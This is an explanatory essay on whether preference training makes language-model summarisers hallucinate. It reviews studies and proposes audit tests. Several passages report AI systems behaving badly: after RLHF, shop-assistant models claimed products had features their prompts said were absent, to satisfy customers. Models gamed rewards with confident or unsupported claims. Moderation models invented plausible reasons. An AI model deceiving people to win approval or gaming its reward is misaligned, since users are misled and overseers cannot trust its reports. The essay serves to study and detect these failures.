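Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. For each statement, they record p, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when they ask it as a multiple-choice question. They also record y, which is 1 if the model claims in conversation that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. Their Bullshit Index is

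index = 1 − |r|, where r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between p and y. An invented example with four televisions shows how it works. A customer asks which of them have an OLED screen, and three different assistants, all with the same probabilities, reply:

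| Television | Probability of an OLED screen | Honest assistant | Overselling assistant | Lying assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 0.1 | no | no | yes |
| **Index** | | **0.01** | **0.35** | **0.01** |

The lying assistant has the same index as the honest one because its claims depend just as closely on the probabilities. Only the sign of r distinguishes them. The index therefore does not measure lying, which is the clearest case of stating something other than what one represents.

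The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. The assistant's prompt listed the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices. The researchers set the feature that the customer wanted as present, absent or unlisted for the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They then compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The figures for Llama 3 8B show how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

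| What the assistant's prompt said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret this as the models becoming less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it, because the models' multiple-choice answers did not shift to match their new claims.

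The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that reward training can make a model contradict information it has. The list of features plays the same part as a source document, and the result does not depend on any theory of belief. However, the set-up encouraged deception, because the reward came from the satisfaction of a customer who could not see the list. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers could read the post that each summary described. The experiment in the table also used sales conversations, so it cannot show how often summarisers contradict their sources.

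The index has problems. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on another test, which look like almost total indifference. But this test included only cases where the assistant had bad news to disclose. An honest model that disclosed it nearly every time could still score close to 1, because its answers would vary too little to show a correlation. The published correlation for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, also implies an index of 0.52, not 0.952. A correlation of −0.048 would give 0.952, so a decimal point may be misplaced.

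### Whether a probability is a belief

The index treats a multiple-choice probability as a belief, which many people would dispute. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions that such a probability measures only how likely a token is in its context. The multiple-choice context also differs from the original conversation. Picking "no OLED screen" from a list of options shows that a model can give the right answer there, but not that it had registered the missing feature while talking to the customer.

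Others think the word "belief" is justified if a model's answers are consistent enough. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's answers to several related questions agree, and finds that larger models pass this check more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it is a useful predictor for highly capable models. By this standard, a belief is whatever makes a model's behaviour predictable, so a small model that places the Java Trench in a different ocean when the prompt changes has, at best, a weak belief about where it is.

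Even if models have beliefs, current tools do not reliably detect them. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they were doing this. All four detectors had worked on ordinary models prompted to lie, and had worked better on more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the study had selected beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

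One reason may be that the probes measure something else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids part of the problem by defining a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By that definition, a summariser contradicts its default belief if it always answers "five to four" to a plain question about the Harwick vote but writes "unanimously" in its summary, though this doesn't show whether it did so to please a rater.

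### Reward hacking without knowledge or intent

Reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it, does not depend on what a model believes or intends. Suppose two summarisers earn more reward by calling split votes unanimous. Both have hacked the reward, even if one internally represents the five-to-four vote when it writes "unanimously" and the other represents only that the council approved something.

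Some descriptions of the same behaviour include intent. Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which is also meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims. Liang and colleagues apply the "hard" kind to models by treating the outcomes a model favours as its "effective intent". That may be a useful way to describe the shop assistant, but the evidence for reward hacking in that case is the change in its claims after training.

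The presence of the right information also doesn't prove reward hacking. The three models in the 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues had no preference training, yet they got facts wrong that they had just given correctly six times. Next-word training alone is therefore enough to produce this kind of error.

The evidence therefore rules out the claim that models make mistakes only because they lack the facts, but it can't yet show that any particular false summary was a lie. Whether a reward caused the error is a separate question that requires before-and-after comparisons like those by Liang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues.

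## Whether preference training makes factual errors more or less common

Comparisons of models before and after preference training have produced mixed results on accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate. But in a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers rated summaries from RLHF models as more accurate than those from supervised models.

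Some people expect preference training to add errors because it teaches a model to please its raters, who often like a confident, detailed answer and don't check it. Others expect it to remove errors because raters can teach a model to stay with its source. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that supervised fine-tuning only gives a model examples to imitate, so developers have no direct way to make a fluent but wrong response less likely. Preference training also uses the responses that raters rejected. If raters reject the Harwick summary because it says 3 million pounds when the article says 2 million, training makes the model less likely to write the wrong figure.

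### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, from 2022, provide evidence for both sides. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned some versions on about 13,000 requests with responses written by labellers. For RLHF, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 requests, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measures hallucination on tasks such as summarisation, where a response should contain only information from the supplied text. Labellers recorded, yes or no, whether each response made something up. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, so human feedback seems to have halved the rate. But this comparison leaves out the models that had only supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to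 follow instructions*, a blog post about the same models, includes them. The first row of this table comes from the post and the others from the paper:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made something up when given a text (all model sizes) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| True answers on TruthfulQA (largest models) | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA (largest models) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

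InstructGPT's hallucination rate is 17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper, both more than twice the rate for supervised fine-tuning. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the largest fine-tuned model 73% of the time.

Part of the reason may be that OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked responses for training. It reversed the order for the final evaluation because it "really" cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a helpful response could be ranked higher despite an invented detail. It also had few relevant examples to learn from, because requests to summarise, answer questions about a supplied text or extract information made up less than 9% of the customer requests in the ranking data.

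On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, InstructGPT did much better than the fine-tuned model, perhaps because labellers spot a popular myth more easily than an invented detail. About half of the fine-tuned model's answers were true, but only 27% were both true and informative. If its summaries were also often uninformative, it would have had fewer chances to make something up.

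The figures also don't show how RLHF changed the hallucination rate, because InstructGPT did not start from the fine-tuned models in the table. OpenAI trained those models for 16 passes through the examples, but trained InstructGPT's starting models for only 2, with some pretraining text mixed in. RLHF reduced the rate if those starting models hallucinated in 25% of their responses, but doubled it if they hallucinated in 8%.

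Another result from the project suggests that RLHF can weaken a model's use of a supplied text. In SQuADv2, a model answers questions about a passage and should say when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest fine-tuned model scored 57.7. The largest RLHF model scored 43.7, or 59.9 when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the RLHF stage, as it did for InstructGPT. The score compares the wording of each answer with that of the correct one, so some of the drop may come from correct answers that were too wordy.

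### Rewarding factual accuracy

Developers can also rank responses by factual accuracy instead of by what people like. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this in two ways, by checking claims against reference texts and by using the model's own confidence. They applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF. When they used reference texts, false claims per biography fell from an average of 6.41 to 4.06, while true claims rose slightly, from 19.03 to 19.94. The gain on medical questions was smaller. False claims fell from 5.50 to 5.25 per answer, but true claims fell by the same amount, from 9.63 to 9.38.

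Training a model on more accurate text can make it less accurate. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without documents to consult. The biographies written with documents were more factual, but fine-tuning on them produced a less factual model than fine-tuning on those written without. DPO also made the model less factual when Lin and colleagues used the document-based biographies as the preferred examples, but more factual when they ranked the model's unaided biographies by accuracy.

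This fits what Kang et al. and Gekhman et al. found about unfamiliar facts, because the documents supplied details that the model had not learned. In summarisation, the same problem should arise mainly when the preferred summary contains something the source lacks.

### Correcting preference pairs

People sometimes prefer a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might reply "Canberra" or write a fuller, more confident sentence naming Sydney as the capital. If the rater chooses Sydney, ordinary DPO makes the error more likely. F-DPO, a method from Chaduvula and colleagues, corrects such pairs before training and then gives extra weight to differences in accuracy.

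They began with about 80,000 pairs of responses from an existing collection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each response 0 if it was factual and 1 if it was hallucinated. They also had a model insert two or three plausible errors into correct responses to create more examples.

The next step, label-flipping, swaps the two responses if the preferred one is hallucinated (label 1) and the rejected one is factual (label 0), so Canberra becomes the preferred answer. If both are factual or both are hallucinated, the original preference stands. The final set had 45,000 pairs. Only the rejected response was hallucinated in 20,000 pairs, both were factual in 15,000, and both were hallucinated in 10,000.

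Training then minimises

loss = −log σ( β × (m − λ × Δh) )

where m measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response. It is the log of the preferred response's probability divided by the rejected one's, minus the same quantity for the starting model, so it begins at 0. Δh is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. When Δh is 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. λ sets the size of the extra margin, and in the main experiments it is 100.

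Suppose β is 0.1. In ordinary DPO, training on a pair starts at half its maximum strength and weakens as m grows, falling to about 5% of the maximum when m reaches 30. With the margin, the strength is still above 99% at that point and doesn't drop to half until m reaches 100. The model therefore keeps learning from a pair like Canberra and Sydney long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

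The researchers tested seven open models that could already follow instructions. These are the shares of responses judged to be hallucinated:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
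| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO for every model, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training, although the paper's abstract claims a consistent reduction. For Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from the margin. Label-flipping alone reduced ordinary DPO's rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone reduced it to 15.0%, and both together reduced it to 8.4%.

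These rates depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which both labelled the training data and scored the results. It rated the factuality of each response from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. On a sample of responses, its judgements correlated with people's at 0.8. But a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels may learn to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, even where those scores are wrong.

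The scores also seem to measure more than factual accuracy. One prompt asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied and scored 1 for factuality, partly because its response was illegal and unethical. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the drop in "hallucinations" may therefore come from more frequent refusals. Something besides factual errors may have lowered the original Qwen3-8B's scores too, because nearly half of its responses also scored below 5 for helpfulness.

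On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, the same judge found hallucinations in 1.7% of the original Qwen3-8B's responses and 3.0% after F-DPO. This rise, from about 14 responses to 24, may be chance, but the fivefold improvement in the main test did not recur. Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence because they don't need a judge. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

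The rise under ordinary DPO may not be typical either. The researchers added invented errors and adjusted the mix of pairs, so their data may contain more pairs in which the preferred response is false than ordinary preference data does. None of these tests measured whether summaries were faithful to their sources.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A wrong answer can't get a higher reward by sounding confident, but the reward often depends only on the answer, so the rest of the response goes unchecked.

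OpenAI's 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI explained that it made more claims overall, both right and wrong. o3 and o1 differed in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show what caused the rise. Newer reasoning models also don't always hallucinate more. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini did, largely because it abstained more often.

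Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. In the medical study by Chen, Zhang and Cai, rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the share of claims without proper support. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at Meta, where models read a post and the relevant policy, explained their reasoning, and decided whether the post broke the policy.

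For each post, the model writes several responses, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of four responses reach the right decision and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right responses +1 and the wrong ones −1. A response with the right decision gets +1 even if the model made up its reasons instead of taking them from the policy.

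As training continued, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but the models had not become better at using the policy. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the shorter explanations, which contained fewer claims to get wrong.

The researchers tracked two kinds of hallucination: misreading or inventing instructions, and making claims that the evidence did not support, such as reasons with no basis in the policy. (They call the first a failure of "faithfulness" and the second a failure of "factuality", but the second is closer to what makes a summary unfaithful.) Reinforcement learning alone increased the first kind, and the output became unstructured or went off topic. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented that but led to more of the second kind. The model wrote orderly, plausible explanations that justified the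 right decision with unsupported reasons, which developers would have missed if they had checked only the format.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, judged both kinds, and a specialised hallucination detector also checked the second. Although the task was moderation rather than summarisation, a summariser could fail in the same way if its reward covered only part of its output.

### Length, silence and missing checkpoints

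A model that writes more has more chances to be wrong. OpenAI's labellers marked each InstructGPT response as hallucinated or not, however many claims it contained. If every claim carried the same independent risk of error, a response with 2.3 times as many claims would be hallucinated 17.2% of the time instead of 7.8%. The number of claims could therefore explain the whole gap between InstructGPT and the fine-tuned models in OpenAI's post. Readers of the longer responses would still see more errors, but a word limit might fix that.

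Error rates can also fall because a model says less. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI told its models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. For its largest RLHF model trained without pretraining text mixed in, this instruction raised the share of true answers from 75.5% to 94.4% but lowered the share that were both true and informative from 75.2% to 58.8%. Reporting only the share of true answers would make the change look better than it was. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by counting true and false claims separately.

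Changes in data and method are harder to correct for. A developer may change the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the reward and the length of training between releases, and outsiders see only the combined effect. They can isolate the effect of preference training if they have the model from immediately before and after it, but few developers release both versions. The makers of open models such as Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 do, which is why Zahraei and colleagues could compare the stages.

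### When errors rise and when they fall

Much of the disagreement disappears once the reward for each extra claim is clear. Suppose a summariser considers adding a detail that has a probability p of being right. It gains 1 point if the detail is right, or if it is wrong and the rater doesn't notice. If the rater notices an error, which happens with probability q, the summariser loses L points instead. Leaving the detail out scores 0. The expected gain from adding it is

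1 − (1 − p) × q × (1 + L)

For a detail with a 50% chance of being right:

| Chance that the rater notices an error | No penalty (L = 0) | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.55 | −0.8 |

With no penalty for errors, adding the detail always raises the expected reward. With a penalty of 3, it does so only if raters notice fewer than half of the errors. Preference training should therefore make errors more common when raters value detail and can't easily check it, and less common when raters check carefully and penalize errors.

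The experiments broadly fit this pattern, since Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had short posts to check and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had long passages. Kang and colleagues showed that removing the penalty for abstaining also reduces guessing, but rewarding caution can make a model too cautious. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility, and it suspects that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately.

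Developers can also push the training too far. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* explains that over-optimisation eventually makes quality worse. For InstructGPT, labellers gave the highest ratings when the KL penalty's coefficient was around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Liu and colleagues at Meta set theirs to 0 because their models then made better moderation decisions. But without the penalty, nothing in the training objective kept the explanations close to their original form, and rewarding only correct decisions did nothing to keep the explanations accurate.

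## How to classify a wrong summary and test for its cause

A wrong summary can earn more than one of the four labels, because each label rests on a different comparison.

| Label | What to compare | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A summary with its source | One summary and its source |
| Bias amplification | The difference between groups or viewpoints in the summaries with the same difference in a stated baseline | Many summaries and figures for the baseline |
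| Reward hacking | Proxy reward with true quality | Summaries from two versions of the model, with scores from the reward model and from careful readers |
| Overfitting | Results on training documents with results on new ones, by the same measure | Both sets of documents, at two or more points in training |

A single summary can establish hallucination, but not bias amplification, reward hacking or overfitting. A model that calls one French writer South Korean may make the same kind of mistake equally often with people of every other background, in which case there is no bias between groups. Evidence for one label also isn't evidence against another. If a developer finds that the reward model favours the word "unanimously", a summary that wrongly uses it still contains a hallucination.

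### Labels that can hold together

Any two of the labels can apply at once. Hallucination and bias amplification both occurred in the experiment by Ladhak and colleagues, where BART assigned false nationalities mainly to people with Asian names. Hallucination and reward hacking overlap when an invented detail, such as "unanimously", earns a higher reward and training makes it more common. Hallucination and overfitting overlap if a summariser trained too long on the same council reports gets every vote in them right but misreports more votes in new reports than it did earlier in training.

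Bias amplification and reward hacking can occur together even when the summaries contain no false sentences. Suppose the newspaper wants a summary to give each side the same share of space as the article does, but most of the labellers are keen swimmers who prefer summaries that give the case for repairing the pool. If training pushes the opponents out of the summaries, the reward rises while the summaries get worse by the newspaper's standard, which is reward hacking. The summaries also have a skew that the article did not have, which is bias amplification.

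Bias amplification and overfitting could overlap in a summariser trained on a small set of reports in which nearly every council treasurer is a man. As training continues, it memorises the sex of each treasurer in those reports but calls more and more female treasurers "he" in new ones. Reward hacking and overfitting overlap when the policy exploits a word that the reward model favours only because of a coincidence in its training data.

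### Whether to name the error or its cause first

Readers and auditors have good reasons to start with the output. A newspaper has to correct "3 million pounds" whatever caused the error, and an auditor who starts with the cause may guess the wrong one.

Fake citations are easy to mistake for a clear case of reward hacking, because an answer with sources impresses anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counted them at successive training stages of three open models. The odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the pretrained model. They were 17 times as high after DPO, and the last stage made no further difference. Most of the increase therefore came before any preference training, so a developer who assumed the reward was the cause would have started work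 on the wrong stage.

Anyone repairing a model needs to know what caused an error, because two errors that look the same may need opposite treatment. If a summariser learned from its reference summaries to invent figures, preference training with careful labellers may fix the problem. If it learned this from the reward model, more training on the same reward will make it worse. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts hallucinations by stage of development and root cause. For example, it links biased training data to socially skewed text, and narrow or misaligned fine-tuning to overconfident wrong answers.

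But a list of what each cause produces is hard to use to find the cause of a particular error. An overconfident wrong answer could also come from a test that rewards guessing or from a reward model that gives higher scores to assertive wording. It makes sense to label the output first, even for developers, because most tests of a cause start from a count of errors.

### Checking claims against the source

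The first test needs only the summary and its source. A person or an automatic detector checks each claim in the summary against the source, and any unsupported claim is a hallucination. If the source supports every claim, the summary has no hallucinations, but it may still leave out the losing side.

The kind of error gives a first clue to the cause. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 hallucinated statements from capable models' summaries and found that the model had misread the source in 83% of them and added an outside fact in 17%. Maynez and colleagues found many more additions than misreadings in the older systems they tested, but those systems were trained on BBC introductions full of additions. The reference summaries are a natural suspect when additions dominate, but if most errors are misreadings, it makes more sense to look at how the model handles long or complicated sources.

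The check can go wrong if the auditor reads a different text from the one the model received. For example, if the software cut off the last ten pages of a long report, the summary may look invented, so the auditor should ask for the exact input.

Automatic checkers can also change during a study. Naboulsi looked citations up in scholarly and legal databases, but the results agreed with hand-checked labels only 46% of the time, so a language model with web search rechecked the citations that the databases had not confirmed. Partway through the project, the model's searches began to fail, and it labeled some real works as fake. If an auditor checked all the early checkpoints before such a fault and all the late ones after it, the fault would look like an effect of training. Checking the outputs in random order prevents this.

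### Resampling

Next, the auditor has the model summarise the same article many times and asks it directly how the council voted. If the sum of money changes between summaries, the model probably has no firm basis for it, as when it is guessing or sometimes fails to retrieve the figure. If every summary contains the same mistake, the cause is more stable and could be an association from pretraining, a habit from the reference summaries or a reward. If the model writes "unanimously" in every summary but always answers "five to four" when asked directly, it can evidently find the vote, so the fault lies in how it writes summaries.

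A few samples are not enough to rule out a recurring mistake. If a model makes the mistake in 30% of its summaries, the chance that three samples all avoid it is 0.7³, or 34%. With ten samples, the chance is 3%.

Models without any reward training also repeat their mistakes, so a repeated error is not specific evidence that the reward caused it. Low semantic entropy also doesn't show that the model is right. RLHF can make a model's outputs more alike in general, so less variation after RLHF doesn't mean that what the model writes is better supported.

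### Swapping names and viewpoints

To test for bias, the auditor changes only a name in the source and compares the summaries. If summaries of the version with a Vietnamese name contain more mistakes, and the difference persists over many articles, the model has added a skew, since the sources differ only in the name. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated summaries of one version, the test gives no evidence of bias, provided the sample was large enough to reveal a difference that would matter.

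That variation has to be measured too. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names chosen to suggest different combinations of race and sex, and each model summarised every version twice, so the difference between the two runs gave the noise level. The prompt asked for three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely stable when the name changed. In the fourth sentence, large shifts in wording were more common between names than between repeated runs for the three open models, but hardly more common for GPT-4o-mini. One applicant for chief executive was credited with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another.

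An audit that compares only group averages can miss such shifts. Nghiem and colleagues also had language models rate the applicants from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the fourth sentence, the average ratings of the groups did not differ significantly. But in 14.0% of cases, the ratings of a single résumé differed by at least 2 points across the eight names, compared with 5.4% when the model read the résumé itself.

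However, the wording in many of these cases was unstable even without a name change. Where a new name greatly changed the fourth sentence's wording, a second run with the name unchanged did so too in 72 to 88% of cases. Without the repeated runs, an auditor would have attributed too much of the variation to the names.

The swap itself can introduce errors. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that must determine whether to change "her" to "him" or "his", and must leave "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged. A language model could handle more complicated rewriting, but it might also make unrelated changes. Some swaps produce implausible cases, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) excluded 22 cases from its test of emergency triage, such as those involving pregnancy or the prostate. It also changed the patient's name and sex separately, which shows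 which of the two a model responds to.

Auditors of news summaries can start with existing test data. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, uses 683 pairs of articles from Steen and Markert's collection. The articles in each pair differ only in whether the people are male or female.

Viewpoints are harder to swap than names. One way would be to rewrite the Harwick article so that the council rejects the repair by five votes to four. If the model's summaries describe narrow approvals as unanimous but report narrow rejections correctly, the model treats the two outcomes differently, but this could reflect how often councils approve things in its training data rather than a bias toward spending.

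### Comparing checkpoints before and after RLHF

To find out whether RLHF adds errors, a developer can have the SFT model and several later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during RLHF) summarise the same documents with the same prompt and length limit. The checkpoints should lie at increasing KL divergences from the SFT model, such as 5, 20, 80 and 300, because errors may fall at first and rise later. If unsupported claims become more common as the divergence grows, RLHF is probably adding them. If they are just as common in the SFT model, RLHF did not introduce the problem.

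A low error rate at an early checkpoint may only mean that the model wasn't really doing the task. Naboulsi's pretrained models gave a citation in 5 to 21% of their answers, compared with 76 to 84% for the finished versions, so they had far fewer chances to invent one. For summaries, the developer should report errors per claim as well as per summary, and note how many claims each checkpoint makes.

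KL divergence is also a poor guide for comparing models, because a divergence that was safe for one may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training three sizes of the open model Pythia with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model severely over-optimised at divergences that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models passed without immediate collapse.

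Even a clear rise doesn't prove that the reward caused it, since other settings may have changed between the two stages. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" reward hacking, and that proof would require changing the reward during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this kind of change by planting known biases in a reward, such as a liking for self-praise, and comparing the results with training on the clean reward. Biases towards particular wording and towards self-praise led to reward hacking on both datasets. The biased reward kept rising while the clean one fell or levelled off. But a bias towards a certain tone had no such effect on one dataset, and neither did a bias towards a certain format on the other. So finding a flaw in a reward model doesn't show that a policy has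 exploited it.

### Comparing the reward model with careful readers

To test for reward hacking, the developer collects two summaries of each document, one from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it. The reward model scores both, and people with enough time to check every claim rate them without knowing which model wrote which. If reward hacking is the cause, the reward should rise after RLHF while the readers' ratings fall. If both rise, the reward is working as intended at that stage of training, even if some errors remain.

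Averages don't show whether the new errors are the ones that earned the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure for this, tested on questions about images. A judge identifies which outputs are reward hacking, and their share is calculated first among all outputs, then among only those that earned more reward than the SFT model's output for the same question. If the second share is larger, the gains in reward are concentrated in bad outputs.

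Suppose a developer compares RLHF and SFT summaries of 200 documents, and the RLHF summary earns more reward in 150 cases. Of all 200 RLHF summaries, 28 (14%) are wrong, compared with 27 (18%) of the 150 that earned more reward. Yao and colleagues would take this higher error rate as a sign that reinforcement learning is creating failures. It isn't conclusive, because the SFT summaries of the same documents may have contained the same mistakes. If 20 of the 27 did, reinforcement learning created at most 7 of these errors and kept the rest. The developer should therefore count the documents where the SFT summary was right, the RLHF summary is wrong and the reward went up.

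A further step is to correct one error, change nothing else and score the summary again. If the reward falls, the reward model scores the error above the correction. If the reward stays the same, the error doesn't affect the score, and if it rises, the error must have some other cause. The test should use errors that the summarising model actually made. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test for reward models, reports that questions were hardest when all the wrong answers were natural, rather than written by a model told to include subtle mistakes. A reward model that catches planted errors may therefore miss many real ones.

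Human ratings can also mislead, because hurried readers miss the same errors as hurried labellers. It helps to have one group rate the summaries quickly and another rate them carefully. The warning sign is approval that rises out of proportion to correctness, as in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

It may be possible to detect reward hacking with less effort during training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that responses GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the SFT model's outputs in their reward model's internal representation. They track the share of outputs that fall beyond the distance within which 99% of ordinary SFT outputs should lie. If that share grows, there is reason to pause training and inspect the outputs. But a summary with one wrong digit may look ordinary by this measure,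 so the absence of a rise is weak evidence that the figures are right.

### Comparing training documents with new ones

To test for overfitting, the developer measures the rate of unsupported claims in summaries of training documents and of new documents of the same kind, at several points in training. The summariser is overfitting if the rate falls for the training documents and rises for the new ones. If the two rates stay equal, it has not overfitted by this measure.

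A test for overfitting needs documents that were not in the training data. News sites often reprint agency stories, so a copy of a training article may turn up in the test set and hide the overfitting. The test documents must also come from the same newspaper and decade as the training articles, because otherwise the test will measure how well the model transfers to other sources or periods.

Equal rates also don't show that the training data are sound. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how a model can learn from its reference summaries to invent details. Such a model will do so when summarising old and new documents alike. The test covers only the summariser, so the developer has to test the reward model separately, on comparisons it did not learn from, to find out whether it has overfitted.

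### What an outsider can still test

The first three tests require only sources and summaries, so a newspaper or hospital that buys a summariser can run them. Comparing successive releases of a product is less informative because so much changes between them. Outsiders can study the training stages more closely in open models, as Naboulsi did, but the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

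Outsiders can also change the prompt. Naboulsi gave each model every question in several forms, including a plain one, one that asked for citations, and one that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. In models past the pretraining stage, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation was 34% with the plain prompt, 45% with the request for length and 74% with the request for citations. A buyer could ask for one summary "with exact figures" and another that is only longer. If errors increase mainly in the summary with exact figures, the request for figures is triggering them. This doesn't show that a reward taught the model to invent figures, because a model that had simply learned to follow instructions might do the same.

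An outsider who lacks the developer's reward model can build a crude substitute. Naboulsi trained one on surface features of citations, such as their number, without information about whether the works existed. It scored the finished model's answer higher than the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs, and in 79% when the two answers differed by at most one citation. An evaluator that looked only at surface features would therefore have rewarded the behaviour, but the real one may have been more careful.

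Outsiders such as buyers usually can't compare training documents with new ones, because they don't know which documents the developer used. They could compare articles from before and after the model's release, but these would also differ in subject.

### An invented example with three checkpoints

A developer tests three checkpoints of one summariser: the fine-tuned model, a lightly optimised version and a heavily optimised one. To look for bias, the developer writes each article twice, changing only the names, which come from group A in one copy and group B in the other. Half the claims come from each copy.

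| | Fine-tuned | Lightly optimised | Heavily optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Unsupported claims | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| With names from group A | 5.5% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| With names from group B | 10.5% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| In training documents | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| In new documents | 8% | 6% | 14% |

The model already hallucinated before RLHF began (the 8% in the first column), so the reward can't have caused those errors. The reference summaries may have caused them, and the developer could check this by counting unsupported claims in the references.

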